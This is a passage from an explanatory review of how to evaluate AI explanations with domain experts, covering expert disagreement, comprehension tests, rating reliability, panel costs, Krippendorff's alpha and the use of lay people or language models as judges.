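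Experts also vary in how they explain an image in words. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries talked through chest X-rays while tracing with the cursor what they were looking at. The regions that two readers traced on the same image had an average IoU of 0.60. Their spoken reasoning had an average similarity of 0.35 on an automatic measure that compares meanings instead of exact words. The two figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Readers differed in the order of their points, the amount of detail and the alternative diagnoses they raised, so an explanation that closely matched one reader's could score badly against another's.

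Several explanations can also be right at once. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a view in the philosophy of science that explanations can coexist without conflict because they serve different goals or simplify at different levels. One physician may write "worsening heart failure" and another "poor kidney function and swollen legs", and both can be right, even though the first explanation would match nothing on the model's list. Using several experts helps if the researcher also scores their explanations against each other. If two physicians typically share three of the eight factors they name between them, a model with an IoU of 3/8 agrees with a physician about as well as a colleague does.

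### Knowing without being able to say

Experts often know more than they can put into words. Radiologists learn to recognise a tumour largely from examples, and when asked what rule they follow, they may give a textbook answer that had little to do with their decision. Tan points out that explaining a judgement can require a deeper understanding than making it, and doubts that people can give valid explanations for some tasks.

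Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, trained volunteers to become specialists in sorting computer-generated shapes called digital embryos into two categories, P and Q. The volunteers learned from labelled examples alone and needed about 760 trials on average. They then explained each of their decisions in writing for readers who had never learned the task.

Five untrained readers rated each explanation for understandability (how well they understood the wording) and explanatory value (how well it accounted for the decision). Across 434 trials, the two ratings were uncorrelated (r = 0.07). For example, one specialist correctly put a shape in category P, wrote "P has light and straight nerve tail", and rated the explanatory value of this 93 out of 100. Readers gave it 91 for understandability but 7 for explanatory value, and none of those who used it chose the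 right category. In general, the specialists rated their own explanations highly whether or not the explanations helped anyone.

Clarity may still matter despite the near-zero correlation. Most of the example explanations that Hegdé and Bart print scored above 90 for understandability, and when nearly all explanations are clear, clarity cannot predict much. When three of the readers later learned the task themselves, their ratings of explanatory value rose, but their understandability ratings did not change significantly. So the readers had been unable to see what the words referred to, and experts might have done better from the start.

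The problem is probably smaller for physicians than it is with digital embryos, because physicians have an established vocabulary for what they see. Still, the most helpful explanations pointed to a particular spot, such as the shading on the right side of the neck, while general descriptions of the shape helped less. A researcher can therefore ask radiologists to outline the region before describing it, so that the outline captures some of what the words miss.

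Explanations written by professionals are also an imperfect standard. Atanasova and colleagues took summaries that PolitiFact fact-checkers had written to justify their verdicts, and removed sentences that gave the verdict away. Annotators read either one of these summaries or an explanation selected by one of two systems, then judged whether the claim was true. They agreed with each other least after reading the human-written summaries, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.40 for the two systems.

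Both annotators reached the correct verdict for 40% of the explanations written by fact-checkers, compared with 30% and 24% for the machine-selected ones. Three judges ranked the human-written explanations best overall, though the two annotators still gave different answers for 47% of them. Agreement was higher for one system, but that does not mean the fact-checkers wrote less clearly, because annotators can also agree that an explanation contains too little information. They did so for 25% of that system's explanations and only 6.5% of the human-written ones.

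### Reasoning alike

Even with a flawless standard, overlap measures only whether the model and the expert rely on the same things, not whether the explanation is understandable or faithful. The changed telephone number is easy to understand and does influence the prediction, but it lowers the model's precision because the physician did not think of it. Conversely, the hospital could replace the model's list with the physician's own six factors under the heading "Why the model flagged this patient". Precision, recall and IoU would all be 1, and the physician would understand every word, but the explanation would be false.

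*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) rightly classes IoU between an explanation and human annotations as a measure of plausibility. Even for plausibility, it is not a good substitute for asking experts what they think of an explanation. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from 1 to 5 without seeing the boxes other experts had drawn. The overlap between the heatmaps and those boxes correlated only moderately with the radiologists' ratings (0.46 and 0.43).

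Saporta and colleagues give three possible reasons why a heatmap overlaps little with an expert's outline. The heatmap may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, such as the drain used to treat a collapsed lung. The heatmap may also misrepresent a model that relies on the right part, which might lead a hospital to reject a good model. Or both the model and the heatmap may be at fault. A low overlap score doesn't show which of these is the reason.

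Qiu's experiments include a case in which a map moved closer to the radiologists and further from the model. Qiu multiplied an ordinary heatmap by a second map, which marks places where an X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. The second map comes from a separate network that plays no part in the prediction. To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered each square of a 16-by-16 grid in turn, recorded how much the model's score changed, and calculated how well these changes correlated with the map:

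| Map | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 53% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 57% | 0.20 |
| Combined map | 64% | 0.15 |

The combined map was also the least faithful for two other models and on a second set of X-rays. Its lead in overlap was less consistent, because it fell behind the other two maps when Qiu used other rules for turning a map into a box. Qiu recommends the combined map for locating a disease, but not for learning why the model predicted it. None of the three correlations is high, so even the most faithful map shows only roughly what influenced the model.

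### Borrowing the words

Creation tasks are more useful when researchers study how experts explain, rather than treating the factors they mention as the correct answers. An expert's own explanation shows which terms their profession uses, how much detail they consider sufficient, and what order makes sense to them. Developers need this information to make a faithful explanation understandable.

In the recordings that Sharma and colleagues collected, half of the radiologists' accounts were no longer than 117 words. The radiologists usually began near the upper centre of the chest and reached the edges of the lungs later. They looked at tubes and other devices early, and at diffuse changes such as fluid in the lungs only after a broader survey. When the patient's history was available, they referred to it in 55% of accounts. They used cautious words such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" in 44%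 of accounts of good images and 84% of accounts of poor ones. A heatmap alone cannot include the patient's history or a warning that the image is poor.

Some of this content reflects the task, because Sharma and colleagues gave the radiologists a framework for their reasoning and asked them to be as comprehensive as possible. A radiologist talking to a colleague would probably say less. Each account took a median of 5.3 minutes. Three other radiologists rated a sample without knowing who had produced each account, and gave the human accounts an average of 4.81 out of 5, against 4.14 for GPT-5.2, the best of three AI models. They scored accuracy, completeness, causal support and location, but not how easy the accounts were to follow.

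Developers can imitate an expert's style only as far as the model's behaviour allows. If a system writes "likely" because radiologists do, rather than because its own probability is moderate, the wording sounds careful but doesn't reflect the model's confidence. In the hospital, the physician's list gives the developers a good reason to replace "billing code 7Q-114" with "a night on the observation ward". The weight stays at +8, and the explanation is as faithful as before. The list also includes missed doses of heart medication. Mentioning them might well make a physician more comfortable with the prediction, but the developers have to leave them out because the model doesn't use them.

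## Testing whether experts have understood

A physician could prefer the list of factors to the paragraph, rate it 5 for clarity, delete nothing from it and even have written a similar list beforehand, and still not know what the model will do with the next patient. Comparing, rating and deleting record the physician's opinion of an explanation, and creating records what the physician would have included. None of these tasks requires the physician to use the explanation. To test whether they can, a researcher has to ask questions about the model that have right and wrong answers.

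### Four kinds of question

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) use three kinds of question in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In simulation questions, people predict the model's output. In verification questions, they check whether a given output agrees with the explanation. In counterfactual questions, they decide whether a change to the input would affect the result. Researchers can also ask people to edit the input until the output changes.

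Suppose the hospital's model simply adds up its factors and flags every patient with a risk of 50% or more. The physician has studied the list for the woman with heart failure and now knows that the billing code means a stay on the observation ward. A second patient, a man, also had three emergency admissions in the past year and lives with a partner. His telephone number has not changed, his kidneys work normally and he has not been on the observation ward.

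| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model flag the man? | No |
| Verification | The screen shows the man as "flagged". Does this agree with the woman's list? | No |
| Counterfactual question | Would the model still flag the woman if she had kept her old telephone number? | No |
| Input editing | Change the man's record so that the model flags him, without adding admissions. | Change his number, reduce his kidney function and add a stay on the observation ward |

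The weights are relative to the average patient, whose risk is 18%. The man's admissions add 16 points and having a partner subtracts 4. His other three values can only lower the result, so his risk is at most 30%. If the woman kept her old number, her 54% risk would fall by at least 9 points. The man needs all three edits, because any two would leave his risk at 47% or less.

The question about the man is a good test because medical knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Many physicians would expect a patient with three emergency admissions to come back, so a physician who answers "no" has probably learned something about the model.

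All three yes-or-no questions in the table have the answer "no", which would be a mistake in a real test. If the model flags one patient in ten and the researcher picks patients at random, a physician who always answers "no" will be right about 90% of the time. If half the patients in the test are flagged, guessing will be right about 50% of the time. Even then, a physician needs a high score to rule out luck, for the same reason that a 14-to-6 split between two explanations could be due to chance.

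### When the explanation gives away the answer

A forward simulation test fails if the explanation contains the answer. If the physician can see the woman's list of weights while predicting the model's output for her, they can add the weights to 18 and get 54%. A paragraph that begins "This patient will probably return, because..." gives them the prediction directly. They would get every question right without knowing anything about how the model treats other patients.

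The usual solution is to separate training from testing. In training, the physician sees patients' records together with the model's outputs and explanations. In testing, the physician sees new records and predicts the outputs, which the researcher withholds. The researcher can also withhold the explanations, to test what the physician has learned about the model in general, or show explanations that point to the relevant evidence without revealing which output it supports.

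Leaks are less of a problem when the explanation is a set of rules for the whole model, since people then have to work out which rule applies. But someone who can follow rules on a screen may not remember them the next day.

The researcher also needs to know how well physicians predict the model without explanations. The benefit of an explanation is

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

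If physicians score 80% with the list and 78% without it, the list has taught them little, however good 80% looks.

### Ninety-eight questions about trees

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports an early survey that combined tests of this kind with rating and comparing. Its 98 questions were about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, chosen because every respondent would know enough about animals. The trees were themselves the models, so their faithfulness was not a concern.

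Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers. Respondents followed a tree to classify an animal (forward simulation) and checked whether a statement matched a tree (verification). They also worked out which of an animal's properties would have to change for the tree to classify it differently (close to input editing), and used a tree to find a rare property within a class, such as flightlessness in birds. They rated how difficult these tasks' questions were. In the other two tasks, they rated whole trees and compared trees in pairs. Piltaver and colleagues put these last so that beginners would have some experience to base their opinions on.

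The 69 respondents were data-mining and AI researchers, other IT specialists and students. All did the classification task, but only 52 completed the survey. Respondents correctly answered 98% of the classification questions, 96% of the verification questions, 88% of the questions about changing an animal's class and 73% of those about rare properties. On the rare-property questions, data-mining experts scored 89% and students 64%. So people who can follow a tree for a single case may still struggle to use it to learn about a whole class.

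Opinions and measurements agreed well on which questions were difficult, since respondents gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions that took longer to answer. Piltaver and colleagues call this correlation high, though they show it in a graph and give no coefficient. The agreement is unsurprising, because respondents had just spent time on the questions they were rating. The correlation was also calculated across questions, not across people, so it doesn't show that the respondents who felt they understood a tree were the ones who did.

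Ratings of whole trees were less informative about performance. Respondents rated trees with more leaves (end points) as harder, and the correlation between the average ratings and the number of leaves was 0.97. But the time they needed to answer a question depended most on how far down the tree they had to go. If the answer was near the top, the size of the rest hardly mattered. A physician may likewise give a long explanation a low rating even though the part they need comes first.

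Respondents to the survey were slower and less accurate when checking a statement that contained a negation, and negation made more difference than the size of the tree. A physician who gets such a test question wrong may have understood the explanation but misread the question.

### New concepts slow people down most

Lage and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not answer from prior knowledge. Of 900 crowd workers, they analysed the answers of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing the practice questions. The rules varied in length, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared.

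A new concept was a combination of conditions that participants had to work out before they could apply a rule. In the hospital, developers might define an "unstable patient" as one with reduced kidney function or at least two emergency admissions, and then use that term in several rules. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time participants needed for a correct answer, so they took about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one. Each extra line added only about 1 second, so the longest sets of rules took 8 to 9 seconds longer than the shortest. Repeating a condition had no significant effect.

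(The paper's text describes the effect of length as significant only for the meals, but the p-values in its results are far smaller for the medicines. The text probably has the two the wrong way round.)

Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined each concept once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled out the combination each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

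None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they apparently dealt with harder rules by taking longer. A researcher who records only accuracy could miss such a difference. Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, although this may be partly because crowd workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

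Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and got more of them wrong. So a physician who can anticipate the model's prediction for a patient may still be unable to say what would change it.

These results are a reason not to invent categories such as "unstable patient". They apply less to a term like "observation ward", which a physician, unlike an alien's cook, would already know.

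### Explanations that are 100, 85, 70 and 55% correct

The rules and trees in these two studies accurately described the system that people had to predict, but explanations of opaque models are often only partly faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment on how much this matters to people who have to predict a model.

The 200 participants were recruited online and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length, among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted where this feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve.

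Baer and colleagues made some heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They practised predicting the class of 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

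| Correctness of heatmaps | Mean prediction accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so participants with the two least correct kinds of heatmap had learned almost nothing. Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% clearly reduced accuracy. Lowering it from 100% to 85% may also have reduced accuracy, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Lowering it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because most participants were already close to guessing.

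Few participants scored near the average of 69.0%. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well, and at 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. A researcher testing a panel of physicians should therefore look at individual scores, because an average of 69% could mean that half the panel understood the model and the other half did not.

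Every participant saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the explanation satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict what the AI would do.

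When the heatmaps were fully correct, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with participants' accuracy (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the statement). At lower levels of heatmap correctness, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among participants who scored below 80%, though that group had only 28 people. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), so checking only their internal consistency would not have revealed how weakly they were related to accuracy.

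This is a serious problem for rating tasks, because a physician who rates an explanation usually can't tell whether it is fully correct.

Participants who predicted the AI well did not always describe it correctly either. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule. Others may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, like the specialists who sorted digital embryos.

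The reverse also happened at 85% correctness, where 17 participants described the right pattern but only eight of them scored at least 80%. Some participants may have been right by luck, because even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description. Asking for both predictions and a description takes little effort, and doing well on both is much better evidence that a physician has understood than doing well on only one.

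### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are useful even if they are rationalisations. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly and the second whether some birds do. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. This explanation did not directly reveal the answer they had to predict, because it concerned a different question.

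The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth give no significance test for the gain in accuracy, and if the two sets of predictions were independent, chance could easily account for it. The results for people also don't support their abstract's claim that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and AI judges. People's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points for follow-up questions that added context, but fell by 2 points for those that GPT-3.5 had written.

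The volunteers' comments help to explain the small gain. An explanation was useful when it stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, but not when the second question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Persuasive details sometimes misled people. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

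AI judges doing the same task gained far more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But AI judges may not be a good substitute for people. On the questions that both answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed.

### Do clinicians overestimate their understanding?

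Neither of these experiments involved domain experts. The main evidence that clinicians misjudge their own comprehension is the study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues cite in their imaging review. They also report that the ophthalmologists' actual comprehension varied between six types of AI output.

For *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025), one investigator interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of eye scans. The AI was meant to detect eye damage caused by cancer drugs. The clinicians were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists.

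The claim that the clinicians studied by Wysocki and colleagues overestimated their comprehension rests on the review by Ud Din and colleagues, and is much less secure than the results of Baer and colleagues. The study's abstract describes ratings of understanding, trust and readiness to use AI, but mentions neither overestimation nor a comprehension test with right and wrong answers. The clinicians generally agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training, which does not sound like overconfidence. Elsewhere in their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe the study as reporting clinicians' self-assessments.

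According to the abstract, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust in the AI when it was wrong about a complex case. Less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions.

Nagendran and colleagues studied clinical decisions and found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them (cited in Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). This does not settle whether clinicians can judge their own understanding, because a physician can understand an explanation perfectly and have good reasons to ignore it. Testing their judgment would require physicians to rate how well they understand a model from their own field and then predict its outputs.

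### What correct predictions can hide

In such an experiment, experts could often predict the model's answers without understanding the model, a problem that Baer and colleagues avoided. Suppose a physician and a model each judge 90% of patients correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A physician who ignores the explanations and gives their own opinion as the prediction will match the model for 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The more accurate the model is, the weaker a correct prediction is as evidence that the physician understands it.

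A comparison group without explanations shows how much of the score comes from medical knowledge. The researcher can also choose patients about whom physicians and the model are likely to disagree, such as the man with three emergency admissions. But a test with only such patients may be a poor measure of how well physicians can predict the model for the patients they usually see.

Artificial tasks solve this problem by making medical knowledge useless, but this also removes the expertise the researcher wanted to study. A cardiologist may notice an error in a partly faithful explanation that someone looking at an abstract curve would miss, but may also fill the gap with their own assumptions, as the pathologists did with ambiguous heatmaps. Baer and colleagues leave open whether expertise would make up for incorrect explanations or make their effects worse, so their thresholds can't simply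 be applied to a hospital.

The expert may also need something other than the ability to predict the model's output. The physician wants to keep the woman with heart failure from being readmitted. Someone who understands the model knows that it would stop flagging her if her record showed her old telephone number, but restoring the number would not treat her heart failure.

In many clinical systems, the clinician sees the model's output and has to decide whether to accept it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The heatmap's contribution was not significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it changed for the worse. It hardly mattered whether those surgeons could have predicted the AI's output. A more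 relevant test would count how often surgeons overrule the AI when it is wrong.

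## Expert time, panel size and agreement between experts

Most studies with domain experts are small because experts are expensive. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Legal experts examined explanations for only ten cases because the work cost "thousands of EUR".

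### What each task costs

Much of the experts' work came before the study. In the study, one expert marked the passages in each case that supported the verdict (a creating task). A second expert judged whether these passages, and those chosen by two automatic methods, supported the verdict and were sufficient to reach it, 30 sets of passages in all. To write the instructions for the judging, four experts had labelled twelve pilot decisions over four rounds and discussed their disagreements. If all four labelled every decision, they made 48 assessments to prepare for the second expert's 30.

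Lay people cost far less than experts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports paying participants £3 for about 20 minutes. They judged three explanations for each of ten claims and answered two attention checks. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid £6.50 for 20 to 30 minutes and six explanations. Each explanation took three to five minutes in *XAI-Arena* and little more than half a minute in the other study, so a researcher should time a few pilot cases before planning a budget.

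The four tasks also differ in their other costs:

| Task | Preparation | Training | Analysis | Reuse for a new explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | Two explanations of each case | A few minutes | Simple for two explanations | Low: it needs its own comparisons |
| Rating | A tested scale | Some scored examples | Simple, with a baseline for each expert | Low: the same experts should rate it |
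| Deleting | Explanations divided into parts, and a list of reasons | Rules on what to remove | Counts for each part and reason | Some: an unclear label is unclear wherever it appears |
| Creating | Cases and careful instructions | Practice cases | Slow: someone has to match the experts' words to the model's factors | High: the same answers can test many explanations |

Explanations created by experts can be reused only while the prediction stays the same. If a new model predicts a low risk for the woman with heart failure, a physician's reasons for a high risk can't be used to test the new model's explanation.

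### Ten physicians for an hour

Suppose ten physicians each give the hospital an hour, including ten minutes for instructions and practice. The illustrative budget below assumes times per judgement that include reading the patient's record.

| Task | Minutes per judgement | Per physician | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 2 | 25 | 250 choices |
| Rating | 2.5 | 20 | 200 rated explanations |
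| Deleting | 5 | 10 | 100 edited lists |
| Creating | 10 | 5 | 50 new lists |

If ten physicians each compare the list with the paragraph for 25 patients, their 250 choices will show each physician's preference quite precisely, but the choices still come from only ten people. To conclude from a sign test that physicians in general prefer the paragraph, the researcher would need at least nine of the ten to lean that way (p ≈ 0.02), since eight would not be enough (p ≈ 0.11). Adding more explanations to the comparison would also leave fewer choices for each pair, because the number of pairs grows quickly.

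With 200 ratings, each physician could rate both explanations for ten patients. If the gap between the two explanations' ratings varied as much among physicians as it did among the six raters in the earlier example, the estimated average gap would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points. The panel could detect a one-point gap but could easily miss one as small as the 0.18 points that Brown and colleagues found.

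For the deleting task, all ten physicians could edit the same ten lists, so that every factor gets ten votes. Even if only one physician in five would find a label unclear, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The researcher could also see whether a complaint is common or limited to one physician, which would not be possible if each physician edited different lists.

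The 50 created lists could cover five patients, with ten lists for each. They would show which factors most physicians mention and how much physicians' lists overlap. But five patients are too few to show how well the model's lists match physicians' lists in general.

### Krippendorff's alpha

To measure how well a panel agrees, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and allows for missing answers. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the Cronbach's alpha of rating scales. The formula is

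α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement about the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose two physicians edit the heart-failure patient's list:

| Factor | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | keep | keep |
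| Changed telephone number | remove | keep |
| Billing code 7Q-114 | remove | remove |
| Kidney function | keep | keep |
| Lives with a partner | keep | remove |

The physicians disagree on two of the five factors, so D_o is 0.4. Together they gave six "keep" answers and four "remove" answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 6 × 4 = 24 combine a "keep" with a "remove", so D_e is 24/45, or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.53 = 0.25. The physicians agree on 60% of the factors, but this is only a little better than chance.

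Alpha can be low even when experts rarely disagree, so the plain percentage of agreement is worth reporting as well. If the first physician had kept everything and the second had removed only the billing code, they would have agreed on 80% of the factors. Alpha would still have been 0, because chance alone produces that much agreement when almost every answer is "keep".

For ratings, Krippendorff's alpha usually measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a 1 and a 5 count 16 times as much as a 4 and a 5. Alpha therefore falls when some raters are stricter than others, even if they all rank the explanations in the same order. For the six physicians who rated the paragraph and the list, alpha is only about 0.07, although five scored the paragraph higher and the sixth scored the two equally. That is far below the minimum of 0.80 that Krippendorff recommended, or 0.667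 for tentative conclusions, but the ratings are still good evidence that the paragraph is clearer than the list.

### Carelessness and real differences

Alpha doesn't show why experts disagree. Repeating a few cases later in the session can help explain it, because a careless physician will often contradict their first answer, while one who holds a different view will usually repeat it. Asking experts for their reasons also helps. A cardiologist and a ward nurse may need different details, and two physicians may disagree in principle about whether a risk model should consider a patient's home life. The physicians may also have read the case differently, for example if only one noticed that two of the emergency admissions were for a broken wrist.

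Vague instructions also cause disagreement. The legal experts who worked with Namazov and colleagues used their pilot rounds to define more precisely when a passage "supports" a verdict. Such discussions should clear up misunderstandings without pressuring experts to give up real differences of opinion.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue that disagreement between experts can reflect a real diversity of professional judgement. They tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. With no information about the expert, the model matched between 2% and 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. They then adjusted the model using each expert's professional background. Adding the expert's written criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely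 partly on criteria they can't put into words. However, some experts may have been hard to match because they scored inconsistently, so this is only indirect evidence of real differences in judgement.

Experts can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual explanations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts reviewed an AI judge's explanations of its scores. One found 73% of the explanations precise and the other 78%, but with those percentages they could have disagreed about anywhere from 5% to 49% of the explanations. They agreed much less about the quality of the explanations than about whether the scores were right.

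If five cardiologists rate a list 5 for clarity and five nurses rate it 2, the mean of 3.5 describes neither group. A report on a small panel can give each expert's score and specialty.

### Five clinicians rate SHAP explanations

Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, asked five clinicians from one institution to rate SHAP explanations of a model that classified whether patients' diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. The clinicians scored seven statements from 1 to 5, and the mean scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest mean was for plausibility (consistency with clinical knowledge). The lowest was for whether the summary plot, which shows each factor's effect across all patients, was easy to understand without technical training.

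With five clinicians, the mean changes by 0.2 if one of them changes an answer by one point. The 95% confidence interval for the mean of 3.60 runs from about 2.5 to 4.7, so the true average rating among similar clinicians could be slightly negative or very positive.

Only one set of answers, four 4s and one 2, fits the published mean, standard deviation and median for that statement. So at least one of the two clinicians who commented that the plot needed additional explanation must have agreed that it was easy to understand.

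The comments were more useful than the scores. One endocrinologist warned that clinicians without data-science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. The developers can act on this warning even though it came from one person, because they can check the reasoning.

Algeffari and colleagues call their result "hypothesis-generating" and say that larger panels need to verify it. This caution is justified, especially because the clinicians had no other kind of explanation to compare against and may have had similar training.

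A very small panel can still establish that an explanation has an obvious fault. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, a single expert judged the automatically selected passages. Nine of the ten sets from one method, and seven of the ten from the other, neither supported the verdict nor were sufficient to reach it, mainly because many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". A second expert isn't needed to confirm that such fragments are unreadable, but in less clear-cut cases, one expert's judgment can't show whether other legal experts would agree.

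### When lay people can stand in

Many researchers avoid the cost of experts by testing explanations with students or crowd workers, or don't test them with people at all. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.70% of those it covered, tested their explanations with people. Many of these papers used college students.

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. Participants judged the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a simulated AI system's rating. One group saw no explanation of the rating, another saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. People prepared all the explanations, so the study measures how readers respond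 to well-made explanations rather than how well they understand a real model.

With the AI's help, the crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' hardly changed (88% to 89%). Written explanations brought the crowd workers close to the journalists' level but did not improve the journalists' performance. When the AI was set up to be wrong, crowd workers were more likely than journalists to follow it.

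Crowd workers and journalists both found the written explanations the most understandable and the version with no explanation the least. The developers would therefore have chosen the same version if they had tested only crowd workers, but they would have misjudged how much it helps journalists. The evidence that the two groups rate alike is weak, because only seven to ten journalists saw each version (the paper's text and table give different numbers).

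The groups' understandability ratings differed significantly only for the version with no explanation, which crowd workers rated higher. The statement they rated began "The presented explanations are comprehensible", although this version had no explanations, so some of them may have rated it generously.

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, compared five lay people with five experts, but these experts were explainability researchers. The images showed everyday subjects such as libraries and volcanoes, and the participants rated how easy each explanation was to understand, from 1 to 5:

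| Source of explanation | Explainability researchers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Image-captioning system | 4.94 | 3.70 |
| Visual question-answering system | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| New method based on the classifier's neurons | 4.18 | 3.24 |

Both groups found the captions easiest to understand, although a caption such as "A bookshelf filled with lots of books" describes the picture and doesn't explain how the classifier works. They disagreed about which source came second. Both groups rated the new method highest for overall quality. Krippendorff's alpha across all the ratings was 0.53.

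The researchers rated the explanations easier to understand than the lay people did, but a hospital can't tell from this how radiologists, who are domain experts, would rate such explanations.

Lay people are a reasonable substitute for experts when the question doesn't depend on knowledge of the field, such as whether a negation or a cluttered layout slows readers down. They can't show whether a radiologist would understand "spiculated margin" or would notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong organ.

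### Language models as judges

Language models are cheaper still. Namazov and colleagues tested most directly whether they can replace domain experts as judges of explanations. Three models answered the same questions as the legal expert who had judged the 30 sets of passages. Their agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance level), ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. But 30 sets is a small sample, and the models tested, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, are far behind the best models of 2026.

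Newer models do better, though mostly in comparisons with lay people. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations, and its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of 48 people recruited online. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and Bewley (2026) also found positive alignment between people and all the image-and-text models they tested. Neither paper recommends replacing people entirely.

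Like human readers, GPT-5.4 had difficulty judging faithfulness. Its ratings were almost unrelated to how much a prediction changed when a program removed the inputs that the explanation ranked highest (a correlation of −0.13).

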